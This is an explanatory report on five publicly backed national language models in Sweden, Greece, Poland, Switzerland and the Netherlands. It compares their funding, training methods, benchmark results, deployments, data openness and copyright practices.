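# National language models in smaller European states: GPT-SW3, GPT-NL, Apertus, PLLuM and Meltemi

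## Who leads the five projects, and who pays for them?

A national language model is a large language model that a country's institutions build, mainly with public money, for its languages and public services. Large language models learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, which lets them draft letters, translate, summarise documents and answer questions. The best-known ones come from American and Chinese companies. Public and non-profit institutions have built their own in Sweden (GPT-SW3), Greece (Meltemi), Poland (PLLuM), Switzerland (Apertus) and the Netherlands (GPT-NL), listed here in the order in which they reached users.

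The most obvious reason for doing so is language. Open models did poorly in Greek because of a lack of Greek training text, according to the Athena Research Center's *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!* (2024). In Rotkiewicz's (2026) interview, *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* ("Why does Poland need its own AI model?"), Marek Magryś, director of the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków, mentioned Silesian dumplings being confused with gnocchi. He also cited independence, which he said access to ChatGPT does not provide.

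That independence is usually called digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run and control the digital systems it depends on. The Dutch research organisation TNO put it first among its reasons when it announced GPT-NL in *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). In Switzerland, the technical university EPFL wrote in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) of a sovereign infrastructure that would offer an open alternative to commercial models. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who has advised GPT-NL, argued that a country has no negotiating position if it only writes rules for technology others build, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026).

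Offices also hold documents that they cannot comfortably send to a foreign company's servers. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, gives police reports and government information as examples. EPFL reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino already translates sensitive government papers with Apertus on its own systems. When AI Sweden released GPT-SW3, it said that companies and public bodies often could not tell what data a foreign model had been trained on or what its licence allowed, and that some models were available only as cloud services. Sensitive data is only a partial argument for a national model, though, because an office can keep its files on its own machines with any model it can download and run there, whatever country the model comes from. The needs for language support and control over the training data are harder to meet with a foreign model.

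### Basic terms

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training; an 8B model has eight billion of them. Developers count training text in tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, on data the developer chose. Continued pretraining means further training a model someone else has trained, here on text in the national language.

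Either way, the resulting model can do little more than continue a text. Developers therefore usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions. Many also add preference alignment, which trains it towards answers that people or another model rate as better.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developers may keep the training data and code private. The developers of a fully open model publish the weights, data and code. An opt-out is a machine-readable notice that a website's owner does not allow its content to be collected for AI training. Computing time is measured in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train these models.

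### GPT-SW3

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with RISE, Sweden's state research institute, and WASP, a large Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems. Magnus Sahlgren headed AI Sweden's language research. WASP contributed through its research arena for media and language, where Johanna Björklund was project manager. WASP (2023) also credits the American chipmaker NVIDIA with support. The team trained the models on Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University. Any organisation could download them by the beginning of December 2023.

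The funder was Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency. AI Sweden named it in the release announcement without giving a sum.

It is hard to establish whether anyone still maintains GPT-SW3. AI Sweden says on its project page, *GPT-SW3*, that the model is not a product, that the centre lacks the resources to provide support, and that users can turn to a developer community on the chat platform Discord. The page lists the same six model sizes as WASP's notice of December 2023, and no newer version. The contact person is now Jonas Lind, head of research for natural language understanding, a title that Sahlgren held in February 2025. AI Sweden describes a path from GPT-SW3 to TrustLLM, a project on models for the Germanic languages, and then to the European project OpenEuroLLM. All this suggests that the makers of GPT-SW3 have stopped developing it and moved on to other projects,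 though AI Sweden has not said so.

### Meltemi

The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), part of the Athena Research Center, released Meltemi on 28 March 2024. Vassilis Katsouros directed the institute at the time. Athena's announcement credits the institute and names no project leader. The researchers had decided to build a Greek model only about a year earlier. They started from the question "If not us, then who?", according to Athena Research Center's *The team behind Meltemi talks to "Kathimerini"* (2024).

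Athena has published no budget for Meltemi, but it does disclose that GRNET, the Greek state's network and computing provider for research, supplied computing time on Amazon's cloud. The first open model for Greek depended on an American company's machines and on a model from the French company Mistral, which ILSP trained further. ILSP has remained in charge and released a successor, Krikri, in 2025.

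### PLLuM

PLLuM's leadership has changed, and its funding is better documented than that of the other projects. A consortium of six institutions built the first version in 2024, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, where Jan Kocoń headed the work. The other members were NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity; the National Information Processing Institute; the University of Łódź; and the Polish Academy of Sciences' institutes of computer science and Slavic studies. Piasecki (2026) traces the idea of a free and open infrastructure for Polish to CLARIN-PL, a research network that had been making language tools for years.

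Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs paid for PLLuM and owns the results (Research in Poland, 2025). The grant was PLN 14,504,392, according to the ministry's list of grants for 2024 (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 16 kwietnia 2026 r*, 2026). The OECD's catalogue of AI policies gives the amount as about €3.4 million (*PLLuM*, 2025).

The grant covered work up to the end of 2024. For the next stage, bringing the models into government offices, the ministry turned to a new consortium, HIVE AI. NASK took over the lead from Wrocław, and Agnieszka Karlińska of NASK's AI research centre headed the consortium. All six founding members stayed, and AGH University in Kraków and the government's Central IT Centre joined them. AGH's Cyfronet centre operates Poland's largest supercomputer, and the Central IT Centre was to help with implementation. HIVE AI ran from 20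 February to 31 December 2025, according to OPI PIB's *HIVE AI*.

NASK's *Supporting Public Administration* gives HIVE AI's total funding as PLN 18,983,055. The ministry's grant list for 2025, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 20 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), gives PLN 18,456,638.75. The list covers seven research institutions but omits the Central IT Centre, whose share may account for the difference of about PLN 526,000. The same list includes a grant of PLN 30,979,252 to NASK for expanding a laboratory for AI applications, which is more than 60% larger than HIVE AI's. The ministry does not connect this laboratory with PLLuM, but if the PLLuM team uses its equipment, the model has cost the state more than the two project grants suggest.

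HIVE AI seems to have ended on schedule. Cyfronet's *HIVE AI* describes the project's aims in the past tense, although NASK still held an event under that name on 19 January 2026. PLLuM has continued at NASK. In its research plan for the year, NASK (2026) assigns the model to its AI Safety Research Center and includes a project, Safety AI, to develop it further. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026) describes plans for a PLLuM-based legal assistant for civil servants, presented in August 2026 by the centre's director, Szymon Łukasik, and the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski. A month later NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, said in Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026) that a version able to interpret images would probably follow before the end of the year.

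NASK has not published a 2026 budget for PLLuM in that plan. It names two national research agencies and the European Commission as the main funders of its cybersecurity and AI research in general. The digital ministry may well still be paying for PLLuM.

### Apertus

Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, led by Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich. They work with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, which operates the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Antoine Bosselut, head of EPFL's natural language processing laboratory, co-leads the initiative. Martin Jaggi, a professor of machine learning at EPFL, sits on its steering committee, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich, was technical lead for the first Apertus models, released in September 2025. EPFL named all three as project leaders when it announced version 1.5 in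 2026. In that announcement, Schlag said the team wanted to provide something organisations could safely build on and was not trying to compete with the leading commercial models.

Most of the public information about Apertus's funding concerns computing time. CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU hours on Alps, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, but that allocation also covers research into other models for particular fields. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, also funded the work. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications provider, contributes as a strategic partner and offers the model to its business customers. EPFL gives no amount in francs for any of these contributions.

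### GPT-NL

TNO builds GPT-NL with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). IO+ names the TNO researcher Selmar Smit as one of the project's founders. Computer Weekly reported that by 2026 the team had around 25 people across several organisations, with Saskia Lensink as product manager and Frank Brinkkemper running research and development.

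The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy pledged €13.5 million to GPT-NL at its launch in November 2023. The subsidy requires GPT-NL to recover its running costs, so organisations that want the weights must request them and pay. Computer Weekly judged that scaling the model up to complement or rival the leading ones would take continued investment beyond this grant. Moerel complained that the Netherlands is good at experiments but reluctant to keep paying for them.

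A second ministry, the Ministry of the Interior, has since become involved in GPT-NL. It pays for three of the first five trials of a beta version, which organisations began testing in February 2026. One trial involves Gem, a virtual assistant that municipalities use to answer residents' questions. Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026) confirms the ministry's funding but gives no sum. The ministry is probably better understood as GPT-NL's first big customer than as its leader, although by April Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) was crediting the project's progress to the ministry's "leadership". In that article, Marco de Bruijn, the ministry's AI policy officer, spoke of supporting the model and testing it in government, and TNO's *GPT‑NL* still presents TNO, SURF and the NFI as its builders. A public version was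 due at the end of 2026, according to CENL (2026), the association of Europe's national libraries.

### What the sums cover

| Project | Lead institution and partners | Named leaders | Public support | In charge at the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 | AI Sweden; RISE, WASP | Magnus Sahlgren | Vinnova, sum not published | AI Sweden, without user support (undated page) |
| Meltemi | ILSP at Athena Research Center | Vassilis Katsouros (institute director) | Amazon cloud time through GRNET, amount not published | ILSP, with a successor model (2025) |
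| PLLuM | Wrocław University of Science and Technology and five others; from 2025 NASK and seven others | Jan Kocoń, then Agnieszka Karlińska | Digital ministry: PLN 14.50 million, then PLN 18.98 million | NASK's AI centre under Szymon Łukasik (August 2026) |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Antoine Bosselut, Martin Jaggi, Imanol Schlag | Over 10 million GPU hours from CSCS; ETH Board, sum not published | The same three (2026) |
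| GPT-NL | TNO, SURF, NFI | Selmar Smit, Saskia Lensink | Economics ministry: €13.5 million; interior ministry for trials, sum not published | TNO, SURF, NFI (2026) |

Only Poland and the Netherlands have published funding amounts. At the OECD's exchange rate, the two Polish grants total about €7.9 million, a little under 60 per cent of the Dutch grant. The Polish and Dutch figures differ in scope, because the second Polish grant paid for pilots in government offices, while separate funds pay for the Dutch trials.

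The Swiss contribution is even harder to compare, because CSCS contributed GPU hours and EPFL gives no price for them. At €1.35 per GPU hour, 10 million hours would cost €13.5 million, which equals GPT-NL's entire original budget, without counting salaries or the purchase of texts. This rate is chosen to make the two figures equal and is not a market price or one that CSCS charges. At double the rate, the Swiss hours would be worth €27 million.

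In a March presentation, GPT-NL (2026) reported that its main training ran on 88 NVIDIA H100 processors and took about a month and a half for each of three passes through the data. That is roughly 285,000 GPU hours, or about a thirty-fifth of the Swiss allocation. At the same illustrative €1.35 per GPU hour, the run would have cost some €385,000, less than 3 per cent of the Dutch grant. Trial runs and failed attempts would add to that, and the Swiss hours covered more than one model. Still, most of the Dutch money must have gone on other things, presumably in large part staff and data. The one Swiss figure covers only computing, so ranking the five countries by spending would mean comparing different things.

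### OpenEuroLLM

Some of the same institutions are also working together in OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European partners that is developing open multilingual models. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, which runs from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2028. Its budget is €34 million, of which the European Commission pays €20.5 million, according to AI Sweden.

The European Commission lists two of the organisations behind the national models among the participants: SURF and Lindholmen Science Park, the Gothenburg company that hosts AI Sweden. The list does not include TNO, the NFI or any Polish, Greek or Swiss institution.

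Sahlgren says Sweden takes part because no single actor can match the resources that models of this size require. In December 2025 the consortium received 10 million GPU hours on Europe's most powerful supercomputers, AI Sweden reported. CSCS alone had put about as many into Apertus and its sister projects. The coordinator, Jan Hajič, told AI Sweden after the first year that the partners still had to find more computing time to create their final models.

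## How were the models built, and how well do they work?

AI Sweden, the Swiss team and TNO trained their models from scratch. ILSP in Athens continued training Mistral 7B, an open-weight French model, on Greek text. The Polish consortium tried both methods, but every PLLuM model it released was built on a foreign one. *PLLuM: A Family of Polish Large Language Models* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) lists the base models: Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, for the 8B and 70B models, and Mistral's Nemo and Mixtral for the sizes in between.

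| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 (2023) | Random weights | 126 million to 40B | 320 billion |
| Meltemi (2024) | Mistral 7B | 7B | About 40 billion |
| Krikri (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | About 91 billion |
| PLLuM (2025) | Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral | 8B to 70B | About 30 or 140 billion |
| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | Random weights | 8B and 70B | 15 trillion |
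| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Apertus 1.0 | 8B and 70B | A further 4 trillion (8B) or 2 trillion (70B) |
| GPT-NL beta (2026) | Random weights | 26B | About 540 billion, read three times |

### What each method costs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. That gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70B version of Apertus 1.0 and roughly 2.5 × 10²³ for GPT-NL, a twenty-fifth as many. Meltemi's Greek training comes to less than a hundredth of GPT-NL's total. It needed so few operations because Mistral had already done most of the model's training.

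By building Meltemi on Mistral 7B, ILSP gave up control over what the model had already learned, and Mistral has not published the training data. A base model also comes with its owner's licence. Meta requires anyone who builds on Llama 3.1 to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, which is why the Polish government's largest model is called Llama-PLLuM-70B. The dependence is limited, because nobody can switch off weights that an office has already downloaded. Training from scratch does not remove all foreign influence either. The design of GPT-NL follows Llama 3, according to its March presentation, although its weights do not come from Meta.

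The Polish team tested the choice most directly by training a 7B model from scratch on its whole corpus, with a tokenizer (the list of text pieces a model splits its input into) made for Polish. The tokenizer cut the average Polish word from 3.14 tokens to 2.19. The model wrote grammatical Polish, but it often invented facts and did much worse on benchmarks than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues blamed a shortage of text, since developers of English-centred models train on trillions of tokens. They put the rest of their effort into adapting foreign base models.

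That result is relevant to GPT-NL, whose 540 billion tokens are only three or four times the Polish corpus. The Dutch team trained on them from 16 June to 15 December, but repeated passes over the same text add no new facts. Apertus avoided a shortage of text by drawing on more than 1,000 languages, so most of its text has nothing to do with Switzerland.

GPT-SW3 dates from an earlier period, when the obvious comparison was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens. AI Sweden trained GPT-SW3 on program code and on text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English. GPT-SW3 can process only 2,048 tokens at once, perhaps three pages. Its test scores show what a public institution could do in 2023, but they don't indicate how a Swedish model would perform now.

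### Meltemi and Krikri

Mistral's tokenizer had few entries for Greek and broke the average Greek word into nearly seven tokens. This made Greek slow to process and reduced how much text fit in each request. ILSP extended the tokenizer from 32,000 entries to about 61,000, which brought the average down to around one and a half tokens per word. The model then had to learn the new entries during its further training.

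For that training, ILSP collected 28.5 billion tokens of Greek. It added 10.5 billion tokens of English to preserve the model's existing abilities, and 600 million tokens of Greek-English translations.

ILSP then compared Meltemi with the original Mistral 7B on six Greek tests. Four were machine translations of English benchmarks. The others were Belebele, a multilingual reading comprehension test, and a set of Greek medical exam questions that ILSP had assembled. Mistral averaged 36.5% and Meltemi 51.4%. Athena announced this as a gain of 14.9%, but it is a gain of 14.9 percentage points, or about 41% over Mistral's score.

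Meltemi's gains over Mistral were uneven. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score rose from 36.5% to 61.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions, it rose only from 45.8% to 52.1%. On ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four answers, it rose from 27.1%, hardly better than guessing, to 43.2%. These improvements are large, but Mistral's scores were very low to begin with, and ILSP measured the gains itself.

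ILSP built Krikri, released in 2025, with the same method as Meltemi but started from Llama 3.1 8B. It extended the model's tokenizer for Greek and trained on 56.7 billion Greek tokens, twice as many as for Meltemi, along with English, translations, mathematics and code. Krikri can handle about 128,000 tokens at once, compared with Meltemi's 8,192. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so ILSP's training data, 91 billion tokens in total, added less than 1%.

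In ILSP's later round of the six Greek tests, Krikri averaged 59.5%, Llama 3.1 8B without ILSP's Greek training averaged 48.7%, and an updated Meltemi averaged 47.9%. Meltemi's score is not directly comparable with the earlier 51.4%, because both the model and the test round had changed. Meta released Llama 3.1 only four months after Meltemi came out, and it was already about as good at these tests as Meltemi. The Greek training still seems to have been worth doing, since Krikri scored 10.8 points higher than Llama. A team that builds on foreign models can move to a newer base, as ILSP did, but it has to repeat the work whenever the base falls behind.

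### PLLuM

The PLLuM team prepared two collections of text. The full corpus held about 140 billion tokens after cleaning, although the figure given elsewhere in the paper is 180 billion. The smaller one held about 30 billion tokens and contained only openly licensed text. Models with "nc" (non-commercial) in their names were trained on the full corpus, and the released models without that label were trained on the smaller one.

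Like ILSP, the team tried adding entries for its own language to Llama's tokenizer. This reduced the average Polish word from 4.27 tokens to 3.30 without making English worse. Yet the resulting models did worse on benchmarks than those that kept the original tokenizer and trained on the full corpus. This does not contradict the Greek result, because the Polish models with the extended tokenizer had trained on at most 10 billion tokens, a quarter of Meltemi's total. The team ran out of time to repeat the experiment on the full corpus.

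A short extra round of training at the end of pretraining, called annealing, worked better and took much less compute. The team used about 500 million tokens of high-quality text, instruction examples and questions generated from Polish Wikipedia, and steadily reduced how much the model changed at each step. This was less than 2% of the text in even the smaller corpus. Annealed models, and the instruction-tuned models made from them, scored far higher and wrote more coherently.

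Kocoń and colleagues also measured how well an early 7B PLLuM model predicted 5,000 Polish news and scientific texts published after they had finished collecting data. It was competitive with Bielik 7B, a Polish model from outside the consortium, and clearly better than the larger Qra 13B. Predicting text well suggests a good command of Polish but not accurate answers, and the from-scratch model had already shown a large gap between the two. The project also built a prototype assistant for public services that looks up verified documents before it replies.

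### What Apertus 1.5 added

The Swiss team released version 1.5 in July 2026. The team continued training its own earlier models, which gave it the savings of continued pretraining without depending on anyone else's weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the new models accept images and audio as well as text, and can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. They also have an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. This mode raised the 8B model's mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points.

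The team added images and sound by turning them into tokens too. A separate program converts each picture into a series of codes from a list of 131,072, and each recording into codes from a list of 4,096. The model learns to predict the next code just as it predicts the next piece of a word. This let the team keep the existing architecture and train on pictures that had no captions. Apertus still answers only in text.

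Xu and colleagues report that the 8B model outperforms fully open models of its class on tests of knowledge, instruction following and culture. It also outperforms every open-weight model they compared it with on instruction following. Specialised models remain better at perceiving images and transcribing English.

The 70B Apertus model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in the Swiss team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.5 had improved but still trailed other open-weight models at tasks that require several independent steps. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing there, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when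 it launched.

### The test on Zurich's city chatbot

The most detailed outside test of Apertus 1.5 comes from Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency. Its chatbot ZüriCityGPT answers questions about the city by retrieving passages from the official website and giving them to a language model, which writes the reply. One version uses Apertus 70B, and the other uses a commercial model, which has been GPT-5.6 Luna since July. Luna is the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so the test did not compare Apertus with OpenAI's best model.

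On 7 August 2026, one person asked both versions the same 20 questions, and Liip's software scored the answers on a scale from 1 to 6. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15. Luna did better on six questions, Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve. Apertus 1.0 had averaged 4.40 on the same questions.

The overall averages somewhat understate Luna's lead over Apertus. Five of the 20 questions are about the chatbot itself, such as whether it speaks French or who it is, and Luna received a 1 for the latter. On the 15 questions about the city, Liip's scores average 4.53 for Apertus 1.5 and 5.40 for Luna, a gap nearly twice as large as the overall one. Apertus 1.0 averages 4.67 on those 15, so the new version's entire gain came from questions about the chatbot. With so few questions, one or two answers can produce a difference like that between the Apertus versions. In real traffic, which is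 a better measure of the upgrade, the share of answers that Liip rates as good rose from 40% with version 1.0 to 59% with version 1.5, compared with 87% for Luna.

Liip considers faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved documents, its most important criterion. In user traffic up to 14 August, Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56 over 287 answers and Luna scored 0.84 over 216. Different people asked each version different questions, but that cannot explain much of the gap, because it also appeared in the controlled test (0.61 against 0.80) and when Liip ran the same 25 real questions through both versions (0.59 against 0.83).

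Differences in retrieval might explain some of the gap between the Apertus and Luna versions of the chatbot Liip tested. The two versions used different models to find and rank documents, and Liip limited Apertus to 16,000 tokens of retrieved text, compared with 32,000 for Luna, because Apertus tokens cost about four times as much. When the Apertus version gave the wrong date for Zurich's population, Liip found that old statistical reports had filled the available space, leaving no room for current pages. The Apertus version scored 6 when asked in German how old the city is but 2 when asked in English, probably because its retrieval model struggled to match an English question to German pages. Liip calls its work a practical report, not a scientific benchmark, and it doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to Apertus itself. But a city choosing a chatbot has to buy the whole system,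 and here the Apertus one was weaker and cost more per token.

### The Amsterdam benchmark

Officials and researchers in Amsterdam tested 31 models for government work in Dutch. They did not test GPT-NL, which *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes as still under active development. The models tested included the first version of Apertus, whose 70B model they compressed to fit their equipment.

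The team graded quality from 1 to 5. To test factuality, they used three machine-translated English question sets. To test honesty, they used 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not answer confidently, for instance because the question contains a false premise. Language models generated these prompts from examples, and the team checked, filtered and corrected them by hand. Three models judged the replies.

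Apertus 70B received a 2 for factuality and a 3 for honesty, while the 8B model received a 2 for both. Llama 3.3 70B, also compressed, received a 3 for factuality and a 2 for honesty. Mistral Small, a 24B open-weight model about the size of GPT-NL, received a 3 for both at less than a quarter of Apertus 70B's cost per prompt. GPT-5 was among the best in factuality but had the lowest honesty score, so Apertus 70B's 3 for honesty is a strength for an office that prefers "I don't know" to a confident mistake. GEITje and Fietje, two older models adapted to Dutch, received the lowest grade for factuality, so training on the national language evidently does not make up for a weak base model.

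The only results for GPT-NL come from its makers. According to their presentation, early results showed it doing better at tasks like summarising than comparable models such as OLMo 2, a fully open American model. Computer Weekly reported that it also outperformed GPT-3 at summarising, but GPT-3 dates from 2020. Summarising is also an easy test, on which most of the models in Amsterdam's comparison, including both sizes of Apertus, got the top grade.

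GPT-NL's short context window is a more serious concern. In March 2026 the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words. Liip gives Apertus up to four times that much retrieved text to answer a single question about Zurich. GPT-NL's fine-tuning was also at an early stage. The team had about 10,000 instruction examples of its own, which it considered a small set. In 2025 it concentrated on teaching the model to follow instructions and left preference alignment for later.

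### Who uses the models

Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times by its first anniversary. That figure does not measure use, because one person or automated system can download a model many times without using it, and a single copy can serve a whole administration. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions, including one by AI Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. These counts are more informative, but they do not show how many people rely on each deployment or version.

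The clearest case is translation in the canton of Ticino. EPFL says the canton already uses Apertus for sensitive papers, while Swissinfo says only that it has decided to move its translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The migration office stands to benefit most, since it handles personal documents in many languages. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for this kind of work, but Liip had not used it in any client project and thought it too early to say how it would use version 1.5. Both positions fit the test results, because translation relies on the model's broad language training and does not require retrieving facts from a large collection of documents.

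GPT-NL's users are still mostly testing it. Each pilot lasts three to six months, and TNO installs the model on the organisation's own machines. One trial tests whether GPT-NL gives residents better answers than the current models in Gem, the municipal assistant, which handled close to 70,000 conversations for nearly 30 municipalities in 2024. Another compares GPT-NL with a commercial model in HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write letters in plain language. The NFI is training GPT-NL to sort forensic evidence, and TNO is trying it on research too sensitive for Microsoft's Copilot. According to CENL, the Dutch national library began studying possible uses in June.

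Two of the first five participants, the NFI and TNO, helped build the model, and the interior ministry pays for the other three trials. None of the trials yet shows that an outside organisation would pay for GPT-NL itself. Saskia Lensink, the product manager, said in TNO (2026)'s progress report that the model need not match the world's best but has to add value in practice. The trials are the right way to find out whether it does. According to Digital Government, ICTU, a Dutch government IT organisation, promised details of them for the autumn.

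The team had planned a broader roll-out for the second half of 2026, but it seems not to have happened by early December. In late September the TNO team told Privacy First, a Dutch privacy organisation, that it was focusing on further collaboration with companies, public bodies and other partners, and mentioned no launch.

Of these models, Poland's PLLuM could reach the most people. HIVE AI's work included an assistant in mObywatel, the state's app for digital identity documents, where people can ask about official procedures. The app is on millions of phones, but that number, like a download count, only measures reach. How many people use the assistant, and how often it answers them correctly, would be better evidence of whether PLLuM works than any of the benchmarks.

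## What do the projects disclose, and can outsiders check it?

Anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights of GPT-SW3, Meltemi, PLLuM and Apertus. Organisations that want GPT-NL have to request it and pay. Only the Apertus team has documented its training data in enough detail for others to reassemble most of it. In the table, "described" means the developers have written about the material without releasing it.

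| Project | Weights | Training data | Training code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 | Published | Described | Described | AI Sweden's own |
| Meltemi | Published | Greek text described, Mistral's data undisclosed | Described | Apache 2.0 |
| PLLuM | Published | Polish text described, Meta's and Mistral's data undisclosed | Described | Varies by model; "nc" models for non-commercial use only |
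| Apertus 1.5 | Published, behind a use policy | Published as a list of public datasets with versions and licences | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NL | On request, for a fee | Openly licensed part published, news archives described | Described | Paid licence for the weights, CC BY for the published data |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers. CC BY allows any reuse that credits the source.

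Kocoń and colleagues call PLLuM "fully open-source" in their paper, but the licence terms differ from model to model. Companies may not use the "nc" models, which were trained on the full Polish corpus, for commercial purposes. The base models are a bigger obstacle to full openness, because Meta and Mistral have not released the data used to train them. Even if the consortium published its whole corpus, outsiders would still see less than 1% of the text used to train Llama-PLLuM. This makes PLLuM an open-weight family, and the same applies to Meltemi and Krikri.

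AI Sweden trained GPT-SW3 from scratch, so it can at least describe all the training data. It also wrote its own licence for the model. A company's lawyers have to study that licence, but they would probably already know Apache 2.0.

TNO announced GPT-NL in 2023 as an open language model, but the weights are not open. Computer Weekly reported that organisations in the trials pay for staff hours and a licence, plus an optional community fee, and that the team had not yet set prices for the wider market. A hosted version was in development. According to *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, GPT-NL was still in closed testing in June, and nobody with access had described its performance on the record.

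The Dutch team has been more open with its data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) presents a collection of permissively licensed text that anyone can download in full from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. For copyrighted texts, the team planned to publish metadata. Outsiders can therefore read part of GPT-NL's training data but cannot examine the model, whereas they can examine PLLuM's model but cannot read its training data.

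Apertus also has conditions for access. People who download it must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the team uses the register of downloads to send them updates. Most of the training data comes from other organisations, so the team publishes a list of the datasets, and users get the data from the original providers. The list is less useful if a provider withdraws or changes a dataset.

### Opt-outs and permissions

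EU copyright law lets developers mine any text they can lawfully access, even to train a commercial model, unless the copyright owner has opted out. The Swiss team follows this opt-out approach, while GPT-NL's team uses only text for which it has explicit permission.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the Swiss team handled opt-outs for Apertus 1.0. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web collections, then took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. In January 2025, it fetched robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect, from each site it could still reach. If the file barred AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked content from every crawl made between 2013 and 2024. For example, if a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers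 in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. Developers who respect robots.txt usually apply it only when they crawl a site.

This removed about 8% of the team's English tokens and 4% of its multilingual ones. The loss was small partly because the team kept text from sites whose robots.txt it could not obtain. Xu and colleagues show the effect of that choice in MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Deleting the sites that object removes about 2% of the material, while keeping only sites that appear in the team's database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96%. Some other image datasets record only the address of a hosting service, so the team cannot apply owners' opt-outs to them, as its public list notes. An owner who opts out now also cannot remove anything from weights that people have already downloaded.

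The team removed only some kinds of personal data. Its software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with markers, but left in names, home addresses and medical histories. The team did not apply this filter to mathematics and code, where it produced too many false alarms.

The Apertus team used a method called the Goldfish loss to stop the model from reciting its training text. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token in a passage. Goldfish training skips some of them, about 2% here, so the model never learns directly what belongs in those gaps. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap and is likely to depart from the original. The team tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between one and 128 times. Even after 128 repetitions, the method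 largely suppressed word-for-word recall, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating a fact about someone in different words.

GPT-NL's team uses out-of-copyright and openly licensed works, public-sector records, and texts licensed from their owners. Its best-known agreement is with more than 30 news publishers, through their association, NDP Nieuwsmedia. The publishers' archives contain more than 20 billion tokens, which IO+ reported would double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. Suppliers have a say in the project through a Content Board. The Dutch national library supplied out-of-copyright works and, according to CENL, has a say in the model's future in return.

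The publishers received no money up front, but suppliers are to share half of the net revenue from licences. If that revenue were a hypothetical €1 million and 30 publishers split half of it equally, each would get less than €17,000. Open Future doubts that GPT-NL will earn much. It would prefer a levy on every commercial model trained on public information, because a contract only binds developers who choose to sign it. The Dutch authors' association, the Auteursbond, has pointed out that it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of the money.

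GPT-NL gives publishers more control than the Swiss system does. It has technical measures to keep users from extracting licensed articles through prompts, and a publisher can withdraw. The team cannot retrain the model after each withdrawal, so the publisher's text stays in the current version and the payments continue until the next one.

In exchange, the Dutch team gives up the open web and even Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence requires adaptations of its text to be shared on the same terms, and the team assumed this might oblige it to release the model openly. Keller thinks that assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the Swiss team did use Wikipedia for Apertus 1.0. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of GPT-NL until September 2025, puts the model's Dutch training text at under 55 billion tokens, about a tenth of the total. One public web collection, HPLT v3.0, has more than 150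 billion tokens of Dutch. An intermediate version of GPT-NL scored lower than the smaller Apertus 8B on four Dutch benchmarks, but Apertus was trained on far more text in all languages, so the comparison cannot show how much the permission rule lowered GPT-NL's scores.

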